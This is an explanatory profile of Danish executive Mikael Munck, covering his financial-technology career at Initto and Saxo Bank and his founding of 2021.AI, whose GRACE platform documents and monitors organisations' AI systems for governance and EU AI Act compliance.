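# Mikael Munck: career in financial technology and the founding of 2021.AI

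## Munck's career in financial technology before 2016

Mikael Munck is a Danish technology executive and the founder and chief executive of 2021.AI, a software company in Copenhagen. The company sells GRACE, a platform that organisations use to develop, run, monitor and document AI systems. Before founding 2021.AI in 2016, Munck worked in banking and financial technology. He ran software companies that sold to banks, co-founded an outsourcing firm, Initto, and then headed technology at Saxo Bank, a Danish bank for online trading.

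Many AI systems in business use machine learning, in which software learns its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A bank can train such a model on past loans and use it to score new applicants. The bank can learn little about why an applicant scored badly by reading the program, so it needs other evidence that the model is sound. It has to know which data went into the model, who tested and approved it, and whether it still performs well in daily use. In business, AI governance means the rules, records and checks an organisation uses to keep track of its AI systems and show that they meet legal and ethical requirements.

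Much of the public record of Munck's career comes from Munck, his companies, or the short biographies that conferences and directories publish. These biographies tend to repeat what their subject supplied, so agreement among them is weak confirmation. There are few other sources for the years before 2009. A better source for his years at Saxo Bank is a 2016 teaching case about the bank's software by Alaranta, Bjørn-Andersen and colleagues in *Cases on IT Leadership*, where Munck appears as a secondary figure.

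### Education and first posts

Munck holds a master's degree in finance from Copenhagen Business School, according to BPM Handbook's *Mikael Munck*, a biography from his time at Saxo Bank. The Org's *Mikael Munck*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts, lists the same degree and two non-degree courses for working managers: a programme in managerial economics at Stanford's Graduate School of Business and a senior executive programme at London Business School. The Stanford entry reads "1W Program", which probably means that it lasted a week. Neither profile includes years for his studies.

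Munck's first jobs are just as hard to date. BPM Handbook lists him as a portfolio manager in banking, choosing and managing investments, then as general manager at SunGard, an American financial software company, and as chief executive of Aloc Bonnier. It describes both companies as suppliers of software and IT services to the financial market. He held all three posts before 2003, when he co-founded Initto. The biography does not make clear how much of SunGard he managed, or which products either company sold under him.

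Trading and risk-management software is a staple of that market. Suppose, for example, that a dealer at a bank agrees to buy ten million euros for dollars, for delivery in three months. The system records the deal's price, its time and the dealer's name. As exchange rates move, it recalculates the deal's value, adds it to everything else the bank holds in euros, and sends a warning if the total exceeds the limit the bank's managers have set. Other parts of the system send the counterparty a confirmation, make the payment on the due date and pass the entries to the accounts. Finally, the bank reconciles its records, comparing them with those of the counterparty or the exchange to find differences.

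A wrong price at the start of this chain produces a wrong risk figure later, and possibly wrong accounts. Banks therefore want a record of each step that an auditor can follow. Anyone who sold such systems dealt with control and documentation long before the term "AI governance" existed, though Munck's biographies do not make that connection for these early posts.

### Initto and the sale to Saxo Bank

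Munck founded Initto with four other Danish entrepreneurs in 2003 and became its chief executive. The company wrote software and provided IT services for other businesses. Its head office was in Ballerup, outside Copenhagen, and it kept a representative office in Oslo, but most of its roughly 200 employees worked in India and Ukraine. Initto marketed these engineers as an extension of the client's own organisation, which Munck argued left clients free to concentrate on their core business.

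These details became public in November 2009, when Saxo Bank announced that it had bought 40% of the company. Greenberg (2009) reported the deal on 4 November in *Saxo Bank acquires a software provider; to step up platforms development*, written for a trade site that follows currency brokers. Greenberg took the deal as a sign that Saxo was speeding up its software work after several years in which its platform had hardly changed while competitors spent millions on theirs. Saxo had also just dropped TradeCommander, its algorithmic trading platform, and Greenberg wondered whether the Initto deal might lead to something similar.

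According to the announcement, Initto had grown by an average of 50% a year since 2003. At that rate, a company would reach about eleven times its original size in six years, which is impressive but easier to achieve from a very small start. The announcement does not specify whether the figure refers to revenue or staff. Al Bawaba's *Saxo Bank acquires a 40% stake in Initto, an IT services provider* (2009) reproduced the text two weeks later, and Euromoney also based its account on it. The three reports therefore count as one source, a press release from the buyer that quotes the seller.

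Later biographies simplify the order of events. According to BPM Handbook, Munck joined Saxo Bank in November 2009 "following the Bank's acquisition of Initto", but Saxo owned only a minority stake at that point. He became the bank's new head of IT within weeks of the first announcement of the deal, in which he still spoke as Initto's chief executive. Saxo still only partly owned Initto for some months after his move. It bought the remaining 60% in 2010 and took full control, according to a factsheet for Greek readers (Saxo Bank, 2011).

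### Chief information officer at Saxo Bank

In his new post as chief information officer (CIO), Munck was responsible for Saxo's IT, which was central to the business. The bank began as a broker in 1992, launched one of the first internet platforms for currency trading in 1997 and obtained a banking licence in 2001. It wrote all its own trading systems, and its people liked to describe it as half bank and half IT company. About a third of its revenue came from private investors, another third from financial institutions, and the rest from "white label" clients, which were other banks and brokers that offered Saxo's platform to their customers under their own brand. A fault in Saxo's software could therefore affect the customers of many other banks.

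Jonas Hedman and Stefan Henningsson wrote the Saxo chapter in Alaranta and colleagues. They had no stake in Munck's reputation, which makes their account more useful than any biography. However, it relies on interviews with Saxo employees, and its main character is Benny Boye Johansen, a manager and later enterprise architect at the bank, so Munck mostly appears as Johansen encountered him. Hedman and Henningsson also dramatise events, opening with dialogue at the end of a meeting and closing with Johansen reclining in an aeroplane seat. They spell the CIO's name as Mikael Munck, Mikael Munch and Michael Munch, and attribute one long quotation first to the chief technology officer and then to Johansen.

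Hedman and Henningsson's chapter covers Munck's arrival only briefly. The new CIO first cut costs and froze all IT projects. He also introduced a new method for developing IT, "The Saxo Way of Working", which the chapter names but does not describe. BPM Handbook credits Munck with tying project management, software development and testing more closely to the bank's strategy, which may be a more generous description of the same reform.

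Saxo Bank's operating income rose by half in 2010, from DKK 2.2 billion to DKK 3.3 billion, according to the bank, so the freeze did not come during a decline. The bank restarted at least one frozen project once a wider reorganisation was largely complete.

Munck also continued to support outsourcing. In January 2013 Saxo signed a long-term agreement with ETNA Software, whose developers in St Petersburg were to reinforce Saxo's core team in Denmark. In the press release, which appears in RUSSOFT's *Saxo Bank and ETNA Software have signed a long-term agreement* (2013), Munck, by then an executive vice president, said that ETNA's first months of work had "renewed our trust in nearshore operations". The arrangement resembles what Initto, which Saxo already owned, used to sell. Because the press release came from the supplier, it is unlikely to include criticism of ETNA's work.

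### The API project

The best-documented part of Munck's tenure is a project to build a shared API for the bank. An API, or application programming interface, is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. For example, a phone app can request a share price and receive it, with both messages in agreed formats. The app's developers do not need to know how the bank's systems work, and the bank can rebuild those systems without breaking the app as long as the formats stay the same.

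Saxo had no such common entrance. It had started with one core system and one trading application, SaxoTrader, which customers installed on a computer. Browser and mobile versions followed in 2006, and then some smaller interfaces for promotional use. Different departments owned these applications, which were written in different languages and connected to the core system in different ways.

The core system offered roughly five kinds of service: reference data such as lists of exchanges, customers' portfolios, trading, charts, and extras such as news and price alerts. If four applications each connect separately to five services, the bank must maintain up to twenty connections. With a shared interface, it maintains nine, five to the services and four to the applications, and each new application adds one more. (This arithmetic is an illustration, not from the case.) Separate connections also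 meant that two applications could show a customer different numbers. Michel André, the chief technology officer, complained of duplication and of work taking longer and longer.

In 2009 customers began to ask for a proper iPhone app. Johansen, who then ran the client applications, saw that it would need yet another connection. His team built a first version on a small API that supplied prices, a list of exchanges and some news, and he looked for money to do the same thing more thoroughly. He had a proposal ready by mid-2010 but never got to present it, because the bank was in the middle of its reorganisation and Munck had frozen IT projects.

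Some months later the bank revived the idea but classed it as infrastructure, so the project went ahead without Johansen, who was responsible for user interfaces. Four Saxo developers and a few from outside worked on it for six months and made limited progress before the bank cancelled it. People at Saxo gave several explanations. No business department owned the project, so nobody outside IT had a reason to defend it. The brief was to make one general interface for the entire trading system, which Johansen called "a big request". The staff who ran the individual services could also choose whether to contribute their time, and many chose to do other things. The project failed during Munck's tenure, but Alaranta and colleagues do not say who decided to cancel it, so the failure cannot be traced to him personally.

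The chapter opens with a scene from January 2011 that is hard to fit into its chronology. According to Hedman and Henningsson, Johansen, André and Christian Lund Hammer, the head of platform development, stopped Munck after a meeting and spent half an hour arguing for reviving the API project. This conversation does not appear in their chronological account. It could have led to the six-month attempt, but it would then be odd that the attempt excluded Johansen. It is safer to treat the scene as an introduction to the story than as evidence of what Munck thought in 2011.

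Saxo reused some of the cancelled project's design principles in TradingFloor.com, a social network it began developing in 2011, where customers could publish their real trades and comment on those of others. The site needed live data from the core system, but the bank rejected another direct connection as too complex and too expensive to maintain. The developers, some of whom had worked on the cancelled project, used an API instead. The work covered much less than the whole trading system, and it had a business case that Johansen had helped to write.

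In January 2013 Johansen organised a one-day workshop on what to do next. Munck, André, Hammer and several technical experts attended. They discussed two scenarios. In the first, Saxo would use an API only internally, to add applications cheaply. In the second, it would also let outside developers build on its trading platform. The second scenario raised the question of whether to admit only selected developers, whose products Saxo would approve, or anyone interested. The group made no formal decision about openness. André thought the internal version made sense whatever the bank decided about outsiders.

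That argument suited the bank's cautious management. Johansen wrote a business case based on the savings from one standard interface, and the investment committee approved it. Opening the platform to outsiders was more speculative and could wait until the technology had been shown to work.

At the same time, the bank was running a programme called "One bank, One platform" to standardise its IT infrastructure. Munck told Hedman and Henningsson that the purpose was to have "fewer duplicate processes running different places in the bank" and to make it easier to add new functions.

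The programme led to two technical choices. Saxo would build its next trading application with HTML5 and JavaScript, the standard languages of web pages, so that one version could run on computers, tablets and phones. The application would get all its data through a REST API, which lets programs exchange data using ordinary web requests. Because traders need prices the moment they change, the developers also had the server send new prices without waiting for a request.

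The result was SaxoTraderGO, which Saxo launched in 2015. The bank previously had four separate products, for browser, PC, smartphone and tablet, the project manager David Jacoby said in an interview for emagine's *behind Saxo Bank's new trading application*. Everything on the customer's screen in SaxoTraderGO came through the API. This resolved the main technical doubt, whether a shared interface could be fast and secure enough for trading. Executives who had hesitated about outside developers grew more positive. Johansen presented the API to the public before 200 guests in Singapore on 17 September 2015, and outside developers had access to its documentation, samples and tutorials from that day.

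Most of the credit in this account goes to Johansen and André. Johansen had the idea, kept it going after the cancellation, called the workshop and wrote the business case. André made the argument for internal use and explained the technical choices. Munck set the conditions, first with a freeze that stopped the proposal and later with a standardisation programme that the API fitted well. He took part in the workshop, but he does not appear in the chapter as a sponsor of the project or in its account of the launch. Machine learning is also absent, although Munck has since said that trading algorithms at Saxo gave him the idea for 2021.AI. The case does document that he spent several years on a problem of large organisations, in which different departments own many systems that do overlapping work.

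### Promotion, award and departure

In January 2014 Saxo promoted Munck to Global Head of Technology and Operations, according to BPM Handbook. The title suggests he was responsible for daily trade processing as well as software. The bank's results changed sharply over these years, according to figures in the appendix to the Saxo case.

| Year | Operating income (DKK million) | Net profit (DKK million) | Average number of employees |
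|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,338 | 643 | 964 |
| 2011 | 3,526 | 617 | 1,413 |
| 2012 | 2,966 | 80 | 1,522 |
| 2013 | 2,861 | 162 | 1,362 |
| 2014 | 3,006 | 381 | 1,456 |

Neither the collapse in Saxo's profit in 2012 nor the later recovery should be read as Munck's record. Saxo attributed the collapse to calm currency markets, according to Finberg's *Saxo Bank Posts 2012 Annual Report* (2013). Institutional Investor's *The 2015 Tech 50* (2015) credited the recovery to the founders, Lars Seier Christensen and Kim Fournais, who in 2012 had turned the bank away from real estate and asset management and back towards trading technology. Income in 2014 was barely higher than in 2012, so most of the improvement must have come from lower costs and charges. Savings in IT may have contributed, but the published figures do not show them separately.

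Biographies of Munck also report that the Danish edition of Computerworld, an IT trade publication, named him CIO of the year in 2012. Computerworld's photographs of the 2021 award ceremony show five nominees and a jury with members from the research firm IDC, the association Dansk IT and Copenhagen Business School. The evidence for Munck's 2012 award comes from the biographies, and the one in BPM Handbook does not give the jury's reasons. That biography also places him on the board of directors of LEADing Practice, an organisation that promotes standard methods for business and IT. It praises him for "developing leading practice" at Saxo, which sounds more like the organisation's own vocabulary than an outsider's assessment.

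It is unclear when Munck left Saxo. Zonebourse's *Mikael Munck*, an entry in a French financial directory, gives no end date for his post there. It lists him as chairman of JourneyXP, a company with a cloud service for winning customers, from 2015 to 2017, but he could have held that role alongside a full-time job elsewhere. In August 2015 Saxo Bank announced in *New Group Chief Operating Officer* that Søren Kyhl, an executive from Danske Bank, would take up a newly created post in January 2016. The announcement does not mention Munck, so it does not show when or why he left. Zonebourse dates his start at 2021.AI to 1 January 2016, but directories often use 1 January when only the year is known.

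## The founding and first years of 2021.AI, 2016 to 2020

### Between Saxo Bank and the new company

Munck left Saxo Bank to join a venture capital fund, according to *The power of AI unleashed* (2024), a profile on 2021.AI's website. He does not name the fund in the profile, and his other biographies do not mention it, so its name and how long he stayed remain unknown.

Munck's time as chairman of JourneyXP ended in May 2017, according to Zonebourse, so it overlapped with the first months of 2021.AI. JourneyXP sold a cloud service and is unlikely to have been the fund itself, but a fund that owned part of it could have put Munck on its board.

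Munck also chaired Copenhagen Fintech, an association for the Danish fintech industry, but no available source dates his term. The Danish Bankers Association, the Financial Services Union and the City of Copenhagen set up the association, according to FinTech Futures' *Copenhagen Fintech opens doors*. It opened in November 2016 with shared offices for start-ups, according to Future Nexus' *Copenhagen Has Opened a Fintech Hub* (2016). An undated biography on 2021.AI's website calls Munck its current chairman, while The Org lists the post as a past one. He had left the post by May 2024, when the slides for Copenhagen Fintech's *General Assembly 2024* (2024) listed Ulrik Nødgaard, head of the banking association Finans Danmark, as chairman and did not include Munck on the board.

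His term may have begun before 2016, during his Saxo years. Copenhagen Fintech grew out of an older association, Copenhagen Fintech Innovation and Research, which Munck may have chaired, and a biographer could easily have shortened its name. He has also been an investor and board member in unnamed technology and cybersecurity companies, according to a speaker biography on an events site of the Danish engineering paper Ingeniøren.

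### Munck's account of the founding

Munck traces the idea for 2021.AI to Saxo's first work with machine learning, around 2010, when the bank was writing algorithms for trading and hedging. When a broker's customers have bought more euros from it than they have sold to it, the broker loses money if the euro rises, so it hedges by buying euros from another bank. A hedging algorithm determines how much to buy and when. With machine learning, it might estimate from past orders whether customers will soon sell enough euros to make the purchase unnecessary. Munck has not described how Saxo's algorithms worked.

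Munck recalls in *The power of AI unleashed* that Saxo could not find anyone locally with the right experience, so it hired people from New York and London and flew them to Copenhagen with their families. They had to write the models from scratch because there was no library like TensorFlow, the free collection of machine-learning components that Google released in 2015. Munck concluded that firms smaller than the largest banks would need a packaged product from an outside supplier. He was looking for one when he joined the venture capital fund, and realised that none existed. A meeting with Danny Lange, a Danish-born machine-learning specialist who had worked at Amazon and Uber, convinced him that he could be the supplier.

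Munck gave a shorter account to Behrens in *5 Q’s for Mikael Munck, Founder and CEO of 2021.AI*, a 2023 interview for the Center for Data Innovation. He again mentioned the foreign specialists and the expense, but not Lange or the fund. He focused on what happened once Saxo had the models. The bank had to retrain them, run them every day and connect them to its other systems, and much of this was manual work. Saxo managed because it had a large IT organisation, which few other companies had.

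The two accounts are compatible, but the one in Behrens explains the product better. Saxo's trouble running its models is a reason to build software, while a shortage of specialists could just as well have led Munck to start a consultancy.

Munck gave both accounts years later, while selling the product whose origin they explain, and some details are imprecise. He told Behrens that he was Saxo's global head of technology and operations at the time, but he received that title only in 2014. He also told her that no open-source libraries were available. Free machine-learning software such as Weka and LIBSVM already existed, although a bank would have needed to do a lot of work to trade with it. The date he gave, "around 2010", is also hard to reconcile with his freeze on all IT projects at Saxo soon after he arrived in late 2009. The bank may have exempted its trading algorithms, or he may have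 meant a year or two later.

2021.AI dates its founding to "late 2016" in *About us*. This is more plausible than Zonebourse's date of 1 January 2016, because a late start leaves time for the venture capital fund and fits Munck's January 2019 remark about what the company had built "in just two years".

### Lange's role and the first team

Munck is usually described as the sole founder. DIKU's *Overwhelming interest for AI and Blockchain at Fintech symposium*, a 2019 report from the University of Copenhagen's computer science department, gives his title as "Founder & CEO". The exception is Invest in Denmark's *The use of ai to power the retail industry* (2021), a set of webinar slides from the Danish foreign ministry, where he is "co-founder and CEO" in the biography and "CEO & Founder" in the caption. The slides list no second founder, so "co-founder" may be a mistake.

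Lange is the most likely candidate for that second founder. Munck says in *The power of AI unleashed* that Lange knew what it would take to create the business, and that "we got together and created a team in Eastern Europe". Lange had been general manager of Amazon Machine Learning, a cloud service for building models, and then head of machine learning at Uber, according to MIT Technology Review's *Danny Lange*. In late 2016, as 2021.AI was starting, he became head of AI at Unity Technologies, which makes software for building video games.

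Lange therefore had a senior job elsewhere from the beginning. His documented roles at 2021.AI were board member and shareholder, both of which Munck mentioned in *Peter Søndergaard joins 2021.AI as a new chairman of the board* (2019). He was still on the board in December 2022, when the company interviewed him for *Ten questions with AI pioneer Danny Lange* (2022), but the later list of directors in *About us* does not include him. He seems to have helped Munck plan the company and assemble its first team, but never to have run it.

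Munck's earlier company, Initto, had also hired in Eastern Europe, employing many of its engineers in Ukraine. Munck does not say which country the new team worked in, and it is unclear when the team was formed. In a text that 2021.AI published in June 2024, he says it was created "almost six years ago", which would mean 2018. However, the text is credited to another publisher, Tribal Content, and may be older than its date on the website. If Munck gave the interview in 2022, the team dates from the company's founding.

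2021.AI also recruited from Saxo. Lars Bjerregaard, a former senior vice president for IT development at the bank, led development at 2021.AI from January 2018 to November 2019, according to The Org's *Lars Bjerregaard*.

### GRACE as a tool for running models

2021.AI built its platform, GRACE, to help organisations develop models and put them into production, meaning daily use. The second step is harder than it sounds. For example, a data scientist at a lender might train a model on five years of past loans and find that it predicts well which borrowers failed to repay. The model is still only a file on one person's computer. The lender has to connect it to the system that receives applications and convert each application into the form of the training data. If the model learned from monthly incomes and the live system supplies annual ones, the scores will be wrong, possibly with no error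 message. The lender also has to record which version of the model produced each score, watch for changes in the results, and replace the model without interrupting the service.

These tasks fall between data science and IT. Data scientists often have little experience running business systems, and IT departments may know little about models. Munck describes "a big gap" between the two groups, and 2021.AI wanted GRACE to serve anyone who worked with the technology. In January 2019 the company promised to support models from development to daily use. It published few technical details with that promise, so it is hard to judge how much of the work the early versions automated.

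Customers could also rent tools from the large cloud companies. Lange argued in *Ten questions with AI pioneer Danny Lange* that such services were too generic for most businesses. They made it easy to build and deploy a model, but the customer still had to monitor it, retrain it and look after the data. He also advised against building the foundations in-house, because a company would then spend 90% of its time on basic software engineering. That left room for platforms like GRACE. Lange had run one of the cloud services and knew them well, but he had an interest in 2021.AI's success. The cloud companies could also add the missing functions themselves, and two of them, Microsoft and Google, were partners of 2021.AI.

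### What Munck learned from clients

Munck expected to sell software, but most clients also wanted people. Very few used only the platform, he says in *The power of AI unleashed*, and even clients with turnover in the billions found it hard to build a data science team. Those that hired data scientists often lost them to better offers. 2021.AI eventually had almost 20 of its own, and Munck believes they came because they could work with colleagues on models that clients would use.

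This demand makes each new client more expensive for a software company to serve, because consulting takes more hours from expensive staff, while an existing program can be supplied to another client at little extra cost. 2021.AI tried to reduce the added expense by packaging code it had written for one client and reusing it for others. According to Munck, the stock of models and code grew every year and made new clients easier to take on. He gives no figures for the savings and does not explain what rights clients had to code written for them.

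Munck started the company believing that the most accurate model would win, which he now calls a misconception. He learned from experience that getting a model into production and keeping it there mattered more, and that a few points of accuracy did not matter "at all".

Models get worse with time because the world moves away from the data they learned from. A lender's model trained when interest rates were low may misjudge borrowers after rates rise. Imagine one model that starts at 92% accuracy and loses a point a month because nobody retrains it, and another that regular retraining holds at 89%. The second model is ahead after three months, and by the end of a year it leads by nine points. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

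The argument is a sound case for maintenance, but "at all" goes too far. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, losing two percentage points of accuracy means 2,000 more wrong predictions, some of them costly. Lange made the same general point in 2022, saying the industry had concentrated on better models when "it's the operational part that matters". His experience at Amazon and Uber gives the view some weight, but he was hardly independent, since a company that sells software for operating models benefits if customers believe it.

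Munck says a lack of data was less of an obstacle than his competitors supposed. In its work on case management for the public sector, 2021.AI had too few records to start with the usual kind of machine learning. The company first used a model that grouped similar processes, and it planned to gather more data during the work. Munck concedes that in rare cases a lack of data can stop a project.

### Money from consultants and the state

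In January 2019 the company finished a funding round it had begun in April 2018. The round raised DKK 20.7 million, about $3.2 million, according to *2021.AI closes funding round and continues impressive growth curve* (2019). The money came from new shares and a loan from the Danish Growth Fund, a state investment fund. 2021.AI did not publish the split, so it is unclear how much of the money it would have to repay.

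One of the new shareholders was the consultancy Valcon. Valcon and another consultancy, QVARTZ, were to advise clients on strategy and reorganisation, while 2021.AI supplied the data science and GRACE. This suited 2021.AI because its clients kept asking for services. Munck said the partnership with Valcon had already led to three client projects.

Munck also announced "an ambitious A-round later in 2019". An A-round is usually a young company's first large investment from venture capital funds. There is no sign that it took place. When 2021.AI next raised money, in August 2020, Nordic 9's *2021.AI raised $1.5 million in funding* (2020) put its previous funding at $4 million. The round completed in January 2019 accounts for $3.2 million of that, which leaves too little for a large round later that year. Tech.eu's *2021.AI develops and delivers Grace, a next generation AI platform*, a funding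 database, doesn't list one either, but it is incomplete, since it also omits the 2020 funding.

2021.AI announced another mixed funding package, worth $2 million, in *2021.AI secures $2 million in new capital* (2020), dated 4 September. It combined new equity, a larger loan from the Danish Growth Fund and grants from Innovation Fund Denmark, a public body that supports research and new technology. Eleven days earlier, Nordic 9 had reported the deal as DKK 12 million, or $1.9 million, of which $1.5 million was equity. It listed the Growth Fund as an equity investor and did not mention a loan, so its equity figure probably includes the loan. By its figures, the grants were about $400,000.

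The company planned to spend the money on marketing and sales. It had just appointed Martin Nørballe as chief operating officer, along with new heads of marketing and sales, and had hired its first employee in the United States. By then GRACE had clients in Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Germany, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, but 2021.AI did not disclose how many in each country.

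It also promised a larger round in the first quarter of 2021, which probably did not happen either. Nordic 9's page lists total investment in the company as $9.49 million, almost exactly the sum of the $4 million raised before 2020, the $1.5 million raised in 2020 and the €3.6 million invested in 2024.

### Peter Søndergaard becomes chairman

On 17 January 2019 the company announced Peter Søndergaard as its new chairman and as an investor. Søndergaard had spent much of his career at Gartner, a large technology advisory firm, where he was an executive vice president responsible for 2,500 analysts and advisers. The announcement describes that job in the present tense, probably because the wording came from an older biography. Gartner evaluates technology suppliers, so a senior executive there could hardly have chaired one without a conflict of interest, and Munck spoke of Søndergaard's time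 at Gartner as past when he talked to Behrens.

The company did not disclose how much Søndergaard invested, or whether his money was part of the DKK 20.7 million. He joined Lange, Michael Sauer and Jens Friis Hjortegaard on the board. Munck said Søndergaard would help 2021.AI, then just over two years old, advise "even the largest companies in the world". Søndergaard's years at Gartner gave him contacts and credibility with such clients.

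In the same announcement, Søndergaard said that organisations using AI learn that they must manage their algorithms, both because the algorithms are valuable to the business and "for regulatory purposes". The European Commission did not propose the EU AI Act until April 2021, but the regulatory reason was already familiar to banks. American supervisors had issued guidance in 2011 on how banks should test, document and monitor their models. To keep a model running, a company also needs much of the information that such guidance requires, such as which version is in use and how well it performs.

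## The move into AI governance, 2019 to 2026

### From models to governance

2021.AI launched GRACE in May 2018 to help clients build AI models. *2021.AI launches GRACE AI Platform* (2018) describes tools for data scientists and "AI as a Service" for clients that had no data scientists. Typical uses were credit scoring, fraud detection and predicting which customers were about to leave. Consultancies could also sell the platform under their own brand. The product description covers data governance and security but doesn't include a function for governing AI models.

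2021.AI probably added the closing paragraph of *Peter Søndergaard Joins 2021.AI as a New Chairman of Board*, which promises "data and AI governance", after the announcement first appeared. One copy from January 2019 closes with a different paragraph about the company, which offers packaged products such as chatbots and doesn't mention governance. The promise is therefore weak evidence that the company was interested in governance from the start.

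Three months later, on 10 April 2019, the company announced an "AI governance module" in *2021.AI releases new version of the Grace AI Platform* (2019). The module was meant to help clients monitor their models, trace how they were made and explain their results. Munck said the market was looking for AI "in production and at scale supported by AI governance". Two days earlier, an expert group appointed by the European Commission had published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, and the company borrowed their vocabulary in its announcement. The group had circulated a draft in December 2018, so 2021.AI had time to prepare.

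Munck later said in *The Enterprise AI company continues its global expansion* that the company had invested heavily in tools for governance, risk and compliance "over the last 18 months". The announcement is undated but cites a market forecast from August 2020. If it appeared that autumn, the investment began in the spring of 2019, when the module came out.

These announcements support Munck's statement in *The power of AI unleashed* that governance has been a core focus since 2019. The interview is probably older than its June 2024 posting date, because Munck calls GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, "new".

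Munck says the change came about because clients, particularly bigger ones, wanted to track how their suppliers used data. This is plausible because a bank that buys a credit model still has to answer to its supervisor for decisions made with it. However, only 2021.AI reports this demand, and none of its announcements from 2019 and 2020 quotes a client asking for governance. The new European guidelines and the arrival of Søndergaard, who was already talking about regulation, may have mattered as much.

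The older business also continued. In *AI Enhanced Retail* (2021), slides Munck prepared for retailers, the pitch begins with a library of pre-built models, and governance is fifth in a list of seven points. On the same slide, Munck promises "full" compliance with the EU AI Act, which was then still a proposal, published less than five months earlier.

### The European assessment list

The expert group's guidelines came with a list of questions for organisations to ask about their own AI systems. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), appeared in July 2020. It covers seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental effects, and accountability. In the online version, an organisation answers the questions and receives a score and recommendations for each requirement.

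Munck (2020), in *The EU takes on Trustworthy AI with ALTAI*, wrote that 2021.AI had contributed as one of 50 selected companies "engaged in an open workstream". This seems to combine two parts of the consultation. DataEthics.eu reported that the expert group interviewed 50 selected companies in depth, and that the open workstream was a separate channel for sharing good practice. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the whole exercise, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

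Munck later described a larger role for the company. In the 2023 interview with Behrens, he said 2021.AI was one of 50 companies the EU had worked with in developing the ethical guidelines themselves. But the expert group had published the guidelines before the pilot began, and the interviews with companies concerned the assessment list, a voluntary checklist. 2021.AI could fairly claim to have given feedback on that list, which is a much smaller role than helping to write the principles behind a law.

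2021.AI built the list into GRACE so that clients could combine it with other assessments and their own ethical criteria. Munck advised organisations to try the free online tool but warned that filling it in was "not enough in itself". An assessment describes a system on one day, but the model and its data keep changing. He therefore recommended software that keeps measuring the system, specifically GRACE.

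### The argument for governance software

Munck argues in *The power of AI unleashed* that regulation is turning governance from a "nice to have" into a "have to have". He says organisations need advanced software to comply because the rules are so complex that "no-one can document this with pen and paper".

The EU AI Act requires some organisations to document their AI systems. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether a person can have a loan. Under Article 11, the provider of such a system must have technical documentation before the system goes on the market and must keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the law's requirements and give the authorities the information they need to check. Most business uses of AI are not high-risk, and a company that only uses a system it has bought does not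 normally have to write this documentation.

The second step of the argument is weaker. Munck sells the software it recommends, and a company's real alternative is ordinary documents and spreadsheets, or the compliance software it already has, rather than pen and paper. Article 11 specifies what the documentation must achieve and does not prescribe a product. It also lets small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, provide the required information in a simplified form.

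Software is more useful when a company has many updates to document. In a hypothetical comparison, a company that updates three high-risk systems once a year has three files to revise, while a bank that retrains 200 models every quarter has 800 updates a year to document. Software that collects the details during training would save the bank a lot of work and prevent gaps in its records. The first company may get little benefit for the price of a subscription.

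### Conflicting rules, ethics and bias

International companies also have to work out which AI rules apply to them, which Munck called the biggest challenge of the moment when he spoke to Behrens in early 2023. 2021.AI had last counted around 160 regulations, guidelines and sets of best practices for AI, and a European company with business in the United States, Canada and Asia had to sort through them. Some rules are "horizontal" and cover AI in every industry, like the EU AI Act. Others are "vertical" and cover a single industry, like the EU's medical device regulation or the American guidance on banks' models. Munck expected years of confusion over whether complying with one set of rules would count as complying with another.

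The AI Act later resolved part of this overlap. For a medical device that contains high-risk AI, Article 11 requires a single set of documentation covering both the Act and medical device law. Software can help with the remaining overlaps by showing which records serve several rules, but only lawyers and regulators can decide whether a record is sufficient. Munck's claim that GRACE supported "all global regulations" was sales talk, particularly as he had just said that the number of regulations kept growing.

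Munck also told Behrens that "responsible" AI combines legal compliance with ethical criteria that each client chooses, and that most of his clients wanted both. This gives clients freedom, but it also makes "responsible" depend partly on what each company decides to measure. Munck expected European law to extend over time to other technologies that affect people, including some easier to understand than AI.

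Asked about risks that conventional algorithms do not have, Munck named bias. A model trained on biased data will repeat the bias in its predictions. If an employer trains a model on ten years of hiring decisions in which its managers tended to pass over older applicants, the model can learn to do the same. A programmer can also write an unfair rule, but someone can read that rule and object to it, whereas bias in a trained model may become visible only when somebody compares its results for different groups. Munck pointed to New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires such comparisons, as the beginning of "a very long journey" of specific rules.

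Munck's most practical advice concerned "shadow AI", meaning AI that people in an organisation use without anyone having an overview. He credited the idea to Søndergaard, who had used the term "shadow IT" at Gartner. The remedy is to keep an inventory of every model, including those built into other suppliers' software. Munck gave the example of a biased model in a human resources department, which the organisation cannot correct if nobody responsible knows it is there. This advice is sound whatever software a company uses, and a spreadsheet would be a start.

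### What GRACE does

The inventory became central to the product. The company's homepage in late 2026, *The Leading European AI Governance Platform*, presents GRACE as a way to register AI systems automatically, monitor them in real time and document their compliance with the EU AI Act and GDPR. Clients can run it in a public or private cloud or on their own computers.

In June 2026 the company combined four of these functions in one module, described in *2021.AI Launches GRACE AI Security, Unifying Four Capabilities Into a Single Module* (2026):

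- AI Auto Registry finds and lists the organisation's AI systems, models and datasets, along with what people use them for, and logs events from the other parts.
- AI Gateway is a single point of access that controls which models employees can use, and for what.
- Chat Guardian checks what an employee types and flags personal or sensitive data before it reaches a model.
- Gatekeeper Agent shows which outside AI tools employees are using.

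Chat Guardian runs on technology from Safe Online, and Gatekeeper Agent runs on technology from Velatir. 2021.AI is therefore building its product partly from its partners' products.

Suppose an insurer finds through the registry that its claims department uses a model to sort incoming claims. The insurer records who owns the model and where its data comes from, and someone completes an assessment of its impact on the people it affects. GRACE then tracks the measures the insurer has chosen, such as how often the model sends claims from different age groups for extra checks. If a measure passes its limit, the platform reports it and may restrict the model, a function Munck described in 2020. The insurer would use these records as the basis of its file for an auditor.

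Some of this work is hard to automate. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, which software can't always detect. The same language model can look identical on a network whether it summarises meetings or ranks job applicants, but the law treats the two uses very differently. A person at the insurer also has to choose the measures and decide how much difference between age groups is acceptable.

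The insurer is invented because the public material on GRACE names clients but doesn't describe any of them going through these steps. Bits & Pretzels' *2021.AI* (2025), an exhibitor's entry for a start-up fair in Munich, lists the law firm Plesner, the Danish Agency for Climate Data and the North Denmark Region as reference customers, without explaining what they use GRACE for. 2021.AI's homepage shows the logos of AXA, Maersk, the hospital Rigshospitalet and others, also without details.

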